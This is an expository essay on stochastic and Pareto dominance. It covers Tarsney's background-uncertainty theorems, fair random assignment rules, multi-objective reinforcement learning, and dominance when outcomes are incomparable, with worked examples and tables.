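Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* generalizes this in its Upper Bound Theorem. The theorem uses the tail probabilities of two options, plotted against value before the background is added. Let G be the area between the curves where the first option's curve is higher, and L the area where it is lower. Let r be the largest ratio between background densities at two points no further apart than the range of the options' own payoffs. If G/L is greater than r, the first option dominates once the background is included. For the gamble against doing nothing, G is 1 and L is 0.5, so the gamble dominates if r is below 2.

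G is larger than L exactly when the first option has the higher expected value. Stretching the background over a wider range brings r down towards 1, so with enough background uncertainty, any option with a higher expected value comes to dominate. The result has several conditions:

- The background value is independent of which action the agent takes and of how it turns out.
- The value of the whole is the sum of the background value and the action's own payoff.
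- The background has exponential or heavier tails, so that there is a limit to how steeply its density can change, in proportion, from one unit to the next.
- The background is spread widely enough compared with the payoffs at stake.

A normal distribution fails the third condition no matter how wide it is. Far out in its lower tail, the density rises so steeply that the one unit above x holds more probability than the two units below it. For those values of x, the gamble lowers the chance of an outcome above x.

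Tarsney works out two cases in which an agent chooses between doing nothing and taking a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving lives. In both cases, the background follows a distribution with exponential tails, and the agent is 95% sure that it lies within 500 lives of the distribution's centre.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Higher expected value if p exceeds | Dominates if p exceeds |
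|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance requires the agent to accept at almost every probability of success at which expected value does. For the long shot, the agent may decline until the probability of success is twelve times as high as expected value requires. Much heavier tails with the same 95% range raise the two thresholds slightly, to 0.260 and 0.0095.

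A second theorem, the Lower Bound Theorem, shows that this leeway is general. When the alternative is to save one life for certain, a long shot can't dominate if its probability of success is much below 1/s, however large the prize. Here s is the width of the range holding the middle half of the background distribution. Tarsney considers it safe to assume that s is at least a billion lives. With s at a billion, dominance would not require anyone to accept a 1 in 10^30 chance of creating 10^52 lives, although its expected value is 10^22 lives.

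He argues that anyone who gives weight to the total value of the world should have such a background. With thinner tails, as the amounts of value considered grew, the agent would become more confident, without limit, that the universe holds a given amount rather than the next larger one, and no evidence supports that confidence. There is also no known upper limit on the size of the universe, and cosmologists have proposed a prior for it with very heavy tails. An agent who gives any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution also has heavy tails overall, because that distribution supplies most of the probability at the extremes when the agent averages over distributions.

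### The scale behind the result

The result assumes no attitude to risk, but it requires a cardinal scale, because one cannot add a background value to a payoff that is only a rank. In the relabelling test, if saving two lives counted as 0.5 instead of 2, the gamble's three results would keep the same order. But its expected value would be negative, and with the same background, doing nothing would dominate it.

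Tarsney replies that the scale can be derived from an ordering. Suppose the agent ranks every combination of an action's result and a background, and this ranking meets the axioms of additive conjoint measurement. The main axiom requires that when combinations share one component, their ranking depends only on the other. The agent can then assign a number to each result and each background so that the sums match the ranking. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero points and a unit.

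This reply works, but it needs an ordering that contains far more than a ranking of results. If saving two lives against one background is exactly as good as saving nobody against a slightly better one, the step from zero to two lives equals the step between the backgrounds. Such judgements measure distances without lotteries. The axioms also require enough possible backgrounds to match every step in this way. The designer's ranking of five medical outcomes contains no such judgements, so background uncertainty can't help her until she supplies them.

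### Objections to the theory

*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to treat the comparison between two options as undefined whenever neither dominates, and recommends dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Under Tarsney's rule, both options are permissible in such cases, which is a definite verdict. But the objection still has force for agents without suitable background uncertainty. A doctor who cares only about one patient may have no large, independent quantity to add to the patient's outcome. Tarsney suggests that even self-interested agents probably have heavy-tailed uncertainty about their own welfare, but that uncertainty would also have to be independent of the choice, which is doubtful for major medical decisions.

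Independence is questionable for altruists too. Someone unsure how much animal suffering matters is therefore unsure about the value of both her donation and the rest of the world. The two values are then correlated, so the theorems no longer apply as stated.

If someone cares about the total and its probabilities are all that matter, she has no grounds for turning down an option that is more likely to reach every possible total. Ignorance about distant galaxies can therefore oblige her to take a gamble here, which may also seem odd because her choice doesn't affect them. To resist this conclusion, she would have to care about the difference she makes separately from how good the world is. Tarsney expects the opposite worry, that dominance will require too many long shots, including some with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. He would accept those gambles because he thinks the case for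 dominance is stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. That is reasonable as far as dominance goes, but such verdicts also rely on the assumptions about the background, which are much less secure. He says little about an infinite universe beyond observing that it threatens expected value at least as much as it threatens dominance.

### Almost stochastic dominance

Economists have relaxed dominance more directly. Suppose one investment pays $1 million with probability 99% and otherwise nothing, and another pays $1 for certain. The first doesn't dominate, because it is less likely to pay at least $1, though hardly anyone would choose the second. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed almost stochastic dominance to cover such cases. One action almost dominates another if the area L, where its tail curve is lower, is at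 most a chosen fraction (below one half) of the total area between the two curves. In this example, L is about one part in 100 million of the total area.

These areas depend on the distances between outcomes, so the rule fails the relabelling test. Suppose the four worst outcomes in the designer's example are numbered 0 to 3, and L may be at most 10% of the total. If full recovery is worth 3.1, the first treatment is ahead over an area of 0.6 and behind over 0.06, so it almost dominates. If full recovery is worth 13, the area where it is behind grows to 6, and the second treatment almost dominates instead. Tarsney's first theorem compares the same two areas, so it fails the test too. In effect, the theorem is that almost dominance between the payoffs becomes full dominance once the background is wide enough.

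One could instead ignore small shortfalls in probability, for example by letting an action be up to one percentage point behind at any pass mark. This rule passes the relabelling test, but it allows an extra 1% risk of death just as it allows an extra 1% risk of missing full recovery. The shortfalls can also add up. If one action is one point behind a second, and the second is one point behind a third, then the first action is two points behind the third.

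### What a finite sample can establish

When the probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated, the main advantage of the betting test by Arnold and colleagues is that an experimenter can check the results after every run and stop at any time. In simulations, three standard tests designed for a fixed sample size far exceeded their 5% limit on false alarms under continuous monitoring. The betting test stayed within the limit and needed about 117 observations on average to detect a real advantage, compared with 126 for the best of the others.

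The paper applies the test to a disputed belief, held by many baseball managers, that pitchers do worse when they face the same batter for the third time in a game. It compares first and third meetings for the pitcher Blake Snell, using 849 pairs from 2016 to 2025. It ranks the results from worst to best for the batter as out, walk, single, double or triple, and home run, without having to decide how many singles a home run is worth. A bettor who started with $1 and bet against the claim that first meetings dominate would have had over $10 after about 300 pairs and over $100 after about 500. At the end of the 2020 regular season, shortly before Snell's manager removed him from a World Series game, she would have had $17.41, a little short of the $20 that a 5% test requires.

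Treating doubles and triples as one grade doesn't weaken this finding. If first meetings dominated on the finer ranking, they would also dominate on the coarser one, so evidence against dominance on the coarser ranking also counts against it on the finer one. But merging the grades could hide a crossing if, for instance, batters hit fewer triples in third meetings. The analysis also assumes that the pairs are independent and alike, and it covers only games in which Snell stayed long enough to face a batter three times.

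Bets in the opposite direction showed no comparable growth, but this doesn't establish that third meetings dominate for the batter, which would require evidence at every pass mark. When the list of outcomes is finite and known, Arnold and colleagues place separate bets at each mark and judge by the smallest resulting fortune. They can guarantee that this test will eventually confirm dominance only if the dominating action leads by a minimum gap at every mark tested. An exact tie at one mark is compatible with dominance, but no finite sample can distinguish it from a slight disadvantage. With continuous outcomes, the test must also leave out the extremes, where any two tail curves come arbitrarily close together.

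This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a new treatment kills none of the first 300 patients. A treatment with a 1% death rate would produce that record about 5% of the time, so the record can't rule out a rate just under 1%. After 3,000 patients without a death, the corresponding limit is 0.1%. If the old treatment never kills, any death rate above zero prevents the new one from dominating, however much more often it cures.

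## Pareto comparisons across several goals

An agent who has several goals, or who chooses on behalf of several people, may have no single overall ranking of the options and know only how the options rank for each goal or person. Each of these rankings is a criterion. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Heo and colleagues find the idea in an 1881 book by Francis Edgeworth.

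Suppose a hospital ranks three drugs by how well they relieve pain and, separately, by how mild their side effects are. Higher numbers are better.

| | Pain relief | Mildness of side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 3 | 1 |
| Drug B | 2 | 2 |
| Drug C | 1 | 1 |

Drugs A and B both dominate C. A and B are incomparable, because A relieves more pain and B has milder side effects.

The numbers show only the order within each column, so the relabelling test now allows a separate change to each column. Pareto dominance passes because it never compares numbers from different columns or the sizes of gaps. A weighted sum fails. With equal weights, A and B tie at 4, but A leads by 6 to 4 if we relabel the best pain relief as 5, and B leads by 6 to 4 if we instead relabel the mildest side effects as 4. Judging each drug by its worse score also fails. B wins by 2 to 1 in the table, but A wins by 3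 to 2 if we add 10 to every side-effect score.

When scores only rank the options on each criterion, adding them up supports only Pareto comparisons. One option has at least as high a weighted sum as another under every order-preserving relabelling of the scores exactly when it is at least as good on every criterion. If it is worse on even one, we can stretch the gap on that criterion until it outweighs all the others, whatever positive weights the agent uses.

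Counting the criteria on which each option is better passes the relabelling test and ranks more pairs than Pareto dominance does. But it treats all criteria as equally important, which the rankings don't establish, and it can produce cycles. Suppose three options score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three criteria. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each on two of the three criteria.

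### How often one option dominates

Suppose k criteria vary independently and never produce ties. Two random options are equally likely to do better on each criterion, so a given option wins on all of them with probability 1/2^k. Either option could be the winner, so the two are comparable with probability 2^(1−k).

| Number of criteria | Chance that two random options are comparable | Expected number undominated among 100 |
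|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 14.3 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 93.8 |

To derive the figure of 5.2 for two criteria, we line up the 100 options from best to worst on the first criterion. Only an option earlier in the line can dominate a later one, and it does so if it is also better on the second criterion. So the option in place i is undominated exactly when it is the best of the first i on the second criterion. The criteria are independent, so this has probability 1/i. The expected number undominated is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19.

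The same argument works for three criteria. The option in place i is undominated if none of the first i options dominates it on the other two criteria. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i of those i options are undominated on two criteria, so each has a chance of that sum divided by i of being undominated. Adding these chances for all 100 places gives an average of 14.3 undominated options, and repeating the step gives the figures for more criteria.

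In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) study dominance as the numbers of options and criteria both grow. They find that dominance almost disappears when the number of criteria reaches about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about 13 criteria for 100 options and 40 for a million. Near this threshold, only about one option in the whole set is expected to be dominated. Their results assume independent, continuous scores but don't depend on how the scores on each criterion are distributed, because replacing each score with its position in the distribution doesn't change which options dominate.

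Real criteria are rarely independent. Dominance ranks more pairs when options that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the others, and fewer when the criteria conflict. For example, when scores on two criteria follow a joint normal distribution, two random options are comparable with probability 2/3 if the correlation is 0.5 and 1/3 if it is −0.5.

Correlation between criteria can make many more pairs of actions comparable. Stochastic dominance is an example, because it is itself a Pareto comparison with the tail probabilities as criteria. With ten outcomes, nine tail probabilities can differ. If these nine criteria were independent, two random actions would be comparable only 0.4% of the time, but the actual figure is 20%. The criteria are correlated because an action that is likely to reach one outcome is usually also likely to reach the next one down.

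The hazard-rate order lacks this advantage. It compares actions by their chances of reaching the next outcome, given that they have reached the current one. For uniformly random actions, these chances are independent, which is why Fried's figure for this order with ten outcomes is also 0.4%.

### Sharing objects by lottery

Suppose a planner allocates objects by lottery, one to each agent, and knows only how the agents rank the objects. The planner needs stochastic dominance to compare the lotteries each agent could get, and a Pareto comparison to combine the results across agents. One allocation is better than another if every agent whose lottery differs between the two gets a stochastically dominant lottery under the first.

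In random serial dictatorship, the planner draws an order of the agents at random, and each agent in turn takes the best object left. The assignment is always Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other assignment dominates it. Economists call this ex post efficiency, because it concerns the result after the draw. However, *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) showed that another lottery may be better for everyone before the draw.

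Aziz (2016), in *A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance*, works through their example. Agents 1 and 2 rank four objects a, b, c, d from best to worst, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Agent 1 is equally likely to pick in any position:

- If she picks first, she takes a.
- If she picks second, she finds a gone when agent 2 went first, which has probability 1/3, and then takes b. Otherwise, agent 3 or 4 has taken b, and she takes a.
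- If she picks third, a and b are both gone, and she takes c.
- If she picks last, she gets d when agent 2 picked third, which again has probability 1/3, and otherwise gets c.

Her probabilities for a, b, c and d are therefore 5/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 1/12. Agent 2 faces the same lottery. Agents 3 and 4 have the same probabilities for b, a, d and c, in that order.

Suppose instead that the planner tosses one coin to decide which of agents 1 and 2 gets a and which gets c, and another to decide which of agents 3 and 4 gets b and which gets d.

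| Probability that agent 1 gets at least | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 6/12 | 11/12 | 1 |
| Coin tosses | 6/12 | 6/12 | 1 | 1 |

The coin tosses stochastically dominate random serial dictatorship for agent 1 and, by symmetry, for the other three agents. So none of the four would prefer random serial dictatorship under any utilities consistent with their rankings.

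The loss comes from chances that the agents would like to trade. Agent 1 has a 1/12 chance of b and would rather have a, while agent 3 has a 1/12 chance of a and would rather have b. Both would gain by trading these chances before the draw. They can't make the same trade afterwards, because agent 1 gets b only when the other agent in the first pair has already taken a, so agent 3 doesn't have it.

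### Ordinal efficiency

Bogomolnaia and Moulin call an allocation ordinally efficient if no other allocation is better in this sense. Ordinal efficiency implies ex post efficiency, and efficiency for the agents' actual expected utilities implies ordinal efficiency. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved a test that Aziz describes as a search for trading cycles, in which each agent gives up some chance of one object for an equal chance of an object she likes better. An allocation is ordinally efficient exactly when no such cycle exists.

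*Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2020) notes that ex post and ordinal efficiency coincide with three or fewer agents, so the example needs at least four. With more agents, random serial dictatorship gives some probability to every Pareto-efficient assignment, so if any lottery over such assignments contains a trading cycle, random serial dictatorship contains it too and is ordinally inefficient. Manea published this result in 2009, and Aziz gives an elementary proof.

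Bogomolnaia and Moulin's alternative, the probabilistic serial rule, treats each object as one unit of probability. All agents draw probability at the same speed, each from their favourite object until it runs out and then from their favourite of those left. In the example, agents 1 and 2 share a while agents 3 and 4 share b. Both objects run out when everyone has half a unit, and the two pairs then share c and d. This gives the same lotteries as the coin tosses.

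The rule is ordinally efficient, but an agent may gain by misreporting her ranking, which she never can under random serial dictatorship. *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023) cites Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof that no rule can guarantee honest reporting, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of agents with the same ranking. A planner may therefore have good reason to accept the loss of ordinal efficiency if dishonest reports would leave her with the wrong rankings.

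### Efficiency for some utilities or for all

An allocation is ordinally efficient exactly when it is Pareto-efficient for some set of expected utilities that fits the agents' rankings. The agents' actual utilities may be different, so an ordinally efficient allocation may not be Pareto-efficient under them. McLennan proved the equivalence in 2002, and Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, extended it to agents whose preferences don't fit expected utility.

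Heo and colleagues give an example in which three agents all rank objects *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst. Agent 1 gets *a* or *c* with probability 1/2 each, and each of the others gets *a* with probability 1/4, *b* with probability 1/2 and *c* with probability 1/4. When everyone has the same ranking, no trading cycle is possible, because an agent can get a better object only if someone else accepts a worse one. So every allocation is ordinally efficient, including this one.

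Suppose all three agents value a at 1 and c at 0, but agent 1 values b at 0.9 and the other two value it at 0.1. If agent 1 takes b for certain and the others toss a coin for a and c, her expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and theirs rises from 0.3 to 0.5. All three gain, but this isn't an improvement under ordinal efficiency because each agent's new lottery is incomparable with the old one.

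This difference comes from two ways of defining efficiency. We can follow Pareto and call an allocation efficient if no change makes people better off, or follow Edgeworth and require that any change that helps someone makes someone else worse off. The two definitions are equivalent when everyone can compare every pair of lotteries. They are not equivalent under stochastic dominance, because a person whose new lottery is incomparable with the old one is neither better nor worse off as far as the planner can tell.

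Heo and colleagues call an allocation unambiguously efficient if every other allocation gives at least one agent a lottery that her current one stochastically dominates. Such an allocation is Pareto-efficient for every set of utilities consistent with the agents' rankings.

The coin tosses in the four-agent example meet this stronger standard. Everyone's top two objects are a and b, and each agent has a 1/2 probability of getting one of them. Any different lottery that doesn't raise an agent's probability above 1/2 is dominated by her current one. But the four probabilities add up to 2, so if one agent's rises above 1/2, another's falls below it.

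Unambiguously efficient allocations are often unavailable if the planner also wants to treat people equally. Under such an allocation, no two agents can both have a chance at the same three objects. If three or more agents all rank the objects alike, an equal lottery violates this condition because it gives everyone a chance at everything. Heo and colleagues show that the loss of efficiency can be large. In their example with 100 agents, equal lotteries give one agent an expected utility of about 0.02 on a scale from her worst object (0) to her best (1). Trades that harm nobody could raise it almost to 1.

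Randomizing the order of choice is therefore risky for a planner who wants to guarantee unambiguous efficiency for all possible rankings. She can randomize the order of two neighbouring agents in an otherwise fixed queue and keep that guarantee, but randomizing the order of three neighbouring agents guarantees only ordinal efficiency.

### Policies with several rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning applies Pareto comparisons to programs that receive several rewards at once, such as one for speed and one for saving energy. Such a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The undominated policies form the Pareto front.

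Researchers often learn many policies on the front and choose among them later. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that preferred trade-offs are hard to predict and may change. For example, a robot's owner may want it to move fast while energy is plentiful and carefully when it runs low. Other methods train a single policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, notes that covering the front in detail becomes hard when there are many objectives. The figures for random options suggest why, since almost every option may then be on the front.

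Someone still has to choose a policy from those that remain undominated. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how engineers at Pinterest choose one for a recommender system with two objectives, one measuring how often users save posts and the other a type of impression. They try 25 trade-off settings, discard the dominated policies and test three of the rest online: one near each end of the front and a balanced one at its "knee", where the front bends most sharply. The rankings alone identify the ends, because each is the best policy on one objective. They don't identify the knee, because relabelling either objective's values can move it even if their order stays the same.

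A welfare function can also choose between undominated policies. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one that gives extra weight to whichever objective does worse. Suppose one policy scores (8, 2) and another (4, 4). If the worse score has weight 0.7 and the better score 0.3, the second policy has the higher weighted total, 4 to 3.8. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first does, 4.4 to 4. The two objectives also need a common scale, because otherwise there is no way to tell which is doing worse.

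Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that small changes in the weights given to different goals can lead to drastically different policies. They also note that users usually see only each policy's expected rewards, so policies that behave quite differently can look identical. Their tools highlight these differences so that people can inspect them before choosing a policy.

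Comparing policies by expected reward also implicitly assumes a cardinal scale. Suppose one policy always earns (4, 4), while another earns (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal chance. The second averages (5, 5) and so dominates on expected rewards. Relabeling the 10s as 6s preserves the order of the rewards but lowers the second policy's average to (3, 3), so the first policy dominates instead. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) warns against discarding policies with dominated averages, because they may still be the best for some users, and uses stochastic dominance to decide which policies to keep.

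### Learning from incomparable answers

People who compare a program's behaviours instead of assigning rewards may be unable to say which of two is better. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by asking for each comparison under stated weights, such as 70% for safety and 30% for speed. Any two behaviours are then comparable in principle. In an energy-management task and a driving task, their method outperformed one that used the true rewards. But the weights supply a trade-off between the goals, which separate rankings on each goal lack. The method also records "equally good" and "can't tell" as the same answer, so it can't distinguish a tie from incomparability.

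In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) have an expert compare two behaviours and give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Existing methods commonly discard pairs that the expert can't rank. Drago and colleagues argue that these pairs are informative because they show where the objectives conflict. In their model, the expert is more likely to answer "incomparable" when one behaviour's advantage varies more from one objective to another.

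Drago and colleagues prove that this extra information has limits. With two objectives, perfect knowledge of how often the expert gives each answer determines the rewards, except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers. The learner can still find policies that are Pareto-optimal for the expert's true objectives if it weights the objectives fairly equally, but it may miss much of the front. Training is also harder because the training error is not convex (roughly, not shaped like a single bowl) in any model that meets their conditions for handling incomparability. Standard methods may therefore stop at a solution that is only locally best. For their own model with two objectives, they show how to find the best solution overall, but they leave the case of three or more open.

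The model always recovers the sum of the objectives, even though the expert never states a trade-off, because it is built on the assumption that the frequency of each answer reflects the size of the differences. Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example is a reason to doubt that assumption, since people may almost always agree about an improvement even when it is tiny. Without the assumption, the four answers would provide only an ordering, which does not determine a unique sum.

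*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) considers judgements from groups of people who want different things. Its selection method puts the judgements in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on each in turn. This resembles random serial dictatorship, with judgements in place of agents. Repeating it with new random orders produces a set of candidates, each Pareto-optimal among those the learner started with. A policy outside the starting set may still dominate them all.

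### Is being undominated enough?

An option can be undominated and still be very poor. If there are no ties, an option that is best on one criterion is undominated even if it is worst on all the others. With ten independent criteria, about 94 of 100 random options are undominated, so an agent learns little about how well she has done from being told that her choice is one of them.

The usual reply is that any further ranking requires information about trade-offs. This is correct for two options that are each better on some criterion, because suitable relabellings can give either one the higher weighted sum. The hospital could supply this information without choosing weights, by deciding that pain relief always comes first and that side effects matter only when two drugs relieve pain equally well. This rule would rank every pair of drugs and pass the relabelling test. But it would also require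 the hospital to accept the worst side effects for the slightest improvement in pain relief, an extreme trade-off that the separate rankings by pain relief and side effects don't imply.

The reply explains why the Pareto comparison stops where it does, but being undominated still doesn't measure achievement. The condition is more useful for finding mistakes. Aziz calls ordinal efficiency "very undemanding", which is why it was surprising that random serial dictatorship fails it. When an allocation fails such a weak test, the planner can make everyone at least as well off, and some people better off, without learning anything more about their preferences.

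## Stochastic dominance when some outcomes are incomparable

Suppose a treatment can end in full recovery, loss of hearing, loss of sight or death. The patient ranks recovery first and death last, but she can't say which disability would be worse and doesn't think they are equally bad. A risky treatment gives her an even chance of recovery or death. A cautious one gives her an even chance of losing her hearing or losing her sight.

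When outcomes are fully ranked, one action dominates another if, for each outcome, it is at least as likely to yield a result at least that good. Here the same test favours the risky treatment.

| Probability of at least | Full recovery | Loss of hearing | Loss of sight | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cautious treatment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The risky treatment has a higher figure in the first column and the same figures in the others, yet it kills half of those who take it, while the cautious treatment kills nobody. If the patient values recovery at 1, each disability at 0.9 and death at 0, the cautious treatment has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5. Those values are consistent with her ordering, so the ordering can't justify ranking the risky treatment above the cautious one.

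The test goes wrong because none of its columns gives the probability of survival. "At least as good as loss of hearing" leaves out patients who lose their sight, and "at least as good as loss of sight" leaves out those who lose their hearing.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell gives an example with the same structure in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. Inga wants good espresso and a calm place to write, and can't rank one against the other. One café offers both, only the espresso, or only the calm, each a third of the time. Another offers both two thirds of the time and is closed the rest, and when it is closed she loses most of a day's writing. The second café passes the outcome-by-outcome test, though it is clearly the worse choice if losing that writing time is bad enough.

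### Upper sets

A set of outcomes is an upper set if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. Survival is an upper set in the patient's ordering, because nothing outside it is at least as good as anything inside it. For partially ordered outcomes, p stochastically dominates q if p is at least as likely as q to land in every upper set. The patient has four upper sets to check: recovery alone, recovery or loss of hearing, recovery or loss of sight, and survival. The risky treatment has a higher probability of recovery (0.5 against 0) but a lower probability of survival (0.5 against 1), so neither treatment dominates the other.

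If there are finitely many outcomes and all of them are ranked, every upper set consists of some outcome and everything at least as good, so the new definition agrees with the old one. With a partial order, there can be far more upper sets than outcomes. If ten mutually incomparable disabilities lay between recovery and death, the outcome-by-outcome test would need 11 comparisons and the full definition 1,024. If no two outcomes are comparable, every set of outcomes is an upper set. An action that is more likely than another to produce an outcome in a given set is less likely to produce one outside it, so dominance never ranks two actions with different outcome probabilities.

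The patient could complete her ordering by ranking loss of hearing above loss of sight, or the other way round. With finitely many outcomes, p dominates q under the definition exactly when it would dominate q under every way of completing the ordering. This holds because, for any upper set, some completion ranks its members above all other outcomes.

Dominance is also still equivalent to agreement among all utilities that respect the ordering. These utilities may now rank incomparable outcomes either way. The proof for fully ranked outcomes still works when upper sets replace pass marks, because the outcomes that such a utility values at or above a given level always form an upper set.

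By Strassen's theorem, p still dominates q exactly when some coupling makes p's outcome always at least as good as q's. We cannot build this coupling from a shared random number, as we can for fully ranked outcomes, because that method needs a single ordering from worst to best. Instead, we must match each bit of q's probability to an outcome of p that is at least as good, without matching more to any outcome of p than its own probability.

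Take any set S of q's outcomes. Only outcomes at least as good as some member of S can receive S's probability, and these form an upper set U that contains S. Dominance gives P(U) ≥ Q(U) ≥ Q(S), so U has enough room. By a version of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, all of q's probability can be shipped if every set has enough room. The patient's treatments fail this condition. The cautious treatment puts all its probability on the two disabilities, and the risky treatment has only a 0.5 chance of recovery to match against it.

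Dominance ranks fewer pairs of actions when some outcomes are incomparable. If two actions' probability distributions over four fully ranked outcomes are drawn uniformly at random, one action dominates the other 50% of the time. This falls to 40% if the two middle outcomes are incomparable, as in the patient's case.

To calculate this, we subtract q's probability of each outcome from p's and look at the signs of the differences. Any given outcome has the only positive difference with probability 1/20 and the only negative one with probability 1/20. Any given pair of outcomes has the only two positive differences with probability 1/10. Action p always dominates when recovery has the only positive difference or death has the only negative one, and these two cases contribute 1/20 each. When the only positive differences are those of recovery and one of the two disabilities, p dominates half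 the time, so each of these two pairs also contributes 1/20. The probability that p dominates q is therefore 1/5, and q is equally likely to dominate p.

The outcome-by-outcome test also passes p in a quarter of the cases where recovery and death both become more likely. It therefore ranks 45% of pairs, but for one in nine of these, some utility function that respects the ordering ranks the pair the opposite way.

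### Infinitely many outcomes

The argument from statewise dominance supports the outcome-by-outcome test only if, whenever one distribution passes the test against another, we can link the two so that the first does at least as well in every state. According to Russell, Easwaran claimed in 2014 that we always can, and Bader and Tarsney repeated the claim. The café example shows that it is false, because one café leaves Inga with nothing a third of the time and the other never does. This does not affect Tarsney's theorems about background uncertainty, because they concern totals on a numerical scale.

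The definition can fail even when every pair of outcomes is comparable, if there are enough outcomes. In Russell's second example, Hell has a circle for every countable ordinal. The countable ordinals extend the sequence 1, 2, 3, … past infinity. There are uncountably many of them, but each has only countably many before it. Higher-numbered circles of Hell are better. Heaven has as many circles, but its lower-numbered ones are better.

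Sepehr will certainly go to Hell if he eats a forbidden fruit and to Heaven if he doesn't. If he goes to Hell, he is certain to do at least as well as any circle of Hell we name. If he goes to Heaven, he has zero chance of doing at least as well as any circle of Heaven we name. Under both choices, therefore, the probability of doing at least as well as a given circle is 1 for every circle of Hell and 0 for every circle of Heaven, so the choices are equal under the outcome-by-outcome test. They differ on the upper set consisting of all of Heaven, which has probability 0 if he eats the fruit and 1 if he doesn't.

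The definition based on upper sets can also fail. Lexy cares about love and money, but any increase in love matters more to her than any amount of money. She can pick up a $100 bill or leave it, and either way her amount of love will be uniformly random between 0 and 1. Every upper set contains all outcomes above some level of love, and may also contain some outcomes at exactly that level, but the probability of landing exactly there is zero. Taking the bill and leaving it therefore give every upper set the same probability, so the definition counts leaving it as at least as good as taking it.

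No coupling supports that verdict. To do at least as well without the bill as with it, Lexy would need strictly more love without it, because if love were equal, the money would make her better off with the bill. But love has the same average in both cases, so it can't always be higher without the bill.

Russell concludes that stochastic dominance should mean what the coupling expresses, and he states this in two ways:

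- P dominates Q if there are a probability space and two random variables on it, X with distribution P and Y with distribution Q, such that X is at least as good as Y at every point.
- P dominates Q if there is a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes whose first members follow P and whose second members follow Q, and which puts all its probability on pairs where the first is at least as good as the second.

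Russell proves that the two definitions are equivalent. The advantage of the joint distribution is that it needs no separate list of states of nature, since a pair (x, y) can stand for the claim that one option would lead to x and the other to y. Russell also proves that the upper-set definition agrees with both whenever the ordering meets a countability condition. All three definitions also agree for discrete distributions over any partial order, so upper sets are enough for a finite list of outcomes.

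### Opaque sweetening

Incomparability also lets an option dominate without doing better in any state. Suppose someone can't rank a week in the mountains (A) against a week by the sea (B). Free breakfast makes the mountain week slightly better (A+), but she still can't rank it against the sea. A single toss of a fair coin determines the outcome of each of two lotteries.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
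| Plain lottery | A | B |
| Sweetened lottery | B | A+ |

Each lottery gives her a 50% chance of the sea. The other outcome is the mountains (A) in the plain lottery and the mountains with breakfast (A+) in the sweetened one, so the sweetened lottery dominates. But on heads the sweetened lottery gives her the sea instead of the mountains, and on tails it gives her the mountains with breakfast instead of the sea. She doesn't consider either result better than what the plain lottery would have given her.

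This can't happen when all outcomes are comparable. If one lottery didn't do better in any state, the other would do at least as well in every state, so the first couldn't be strictly better.

The argument for the sweetened lottery has three premises:

1. Lotteries that give the same outcomes the same probabilities are equally good. The plain lottery is therefore exactly as good as a reversed one, which gives B on heads and A on tails.
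2. A lottery is better than another if it does at least as well in every state and better in a state that may occur. The sweetened lottery matches the reversed one on heads and beats it on tails.
3. An option that is better than a second option is also better than anything exactly as good as the second.

So the sweetened lottery is better than the plain one. *Take the Sugar* (Hare 2010) argues for the same choice. The breakfast is a reason to take the sweetened lottery, and the plain lottery doesn't offset it with a better chance of either week. However she came to rank the mountains against the sea, the sweetened lottery would also have the higher expected utility, by half the value of the breakfast.

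Bader (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance and Opaque Sweetening*, argues that stochastic dominance is the right way to compare lotteries even when some outcomes are incomparable, and so also favours the sweetened lottery. Russell's criticism of the claim that Bader repeats doesn't affect this case, because the sweetened lottery is at least as likely as the other to give an outcome in each upper set, and swapping heads and tails pairs their outcomes as required.

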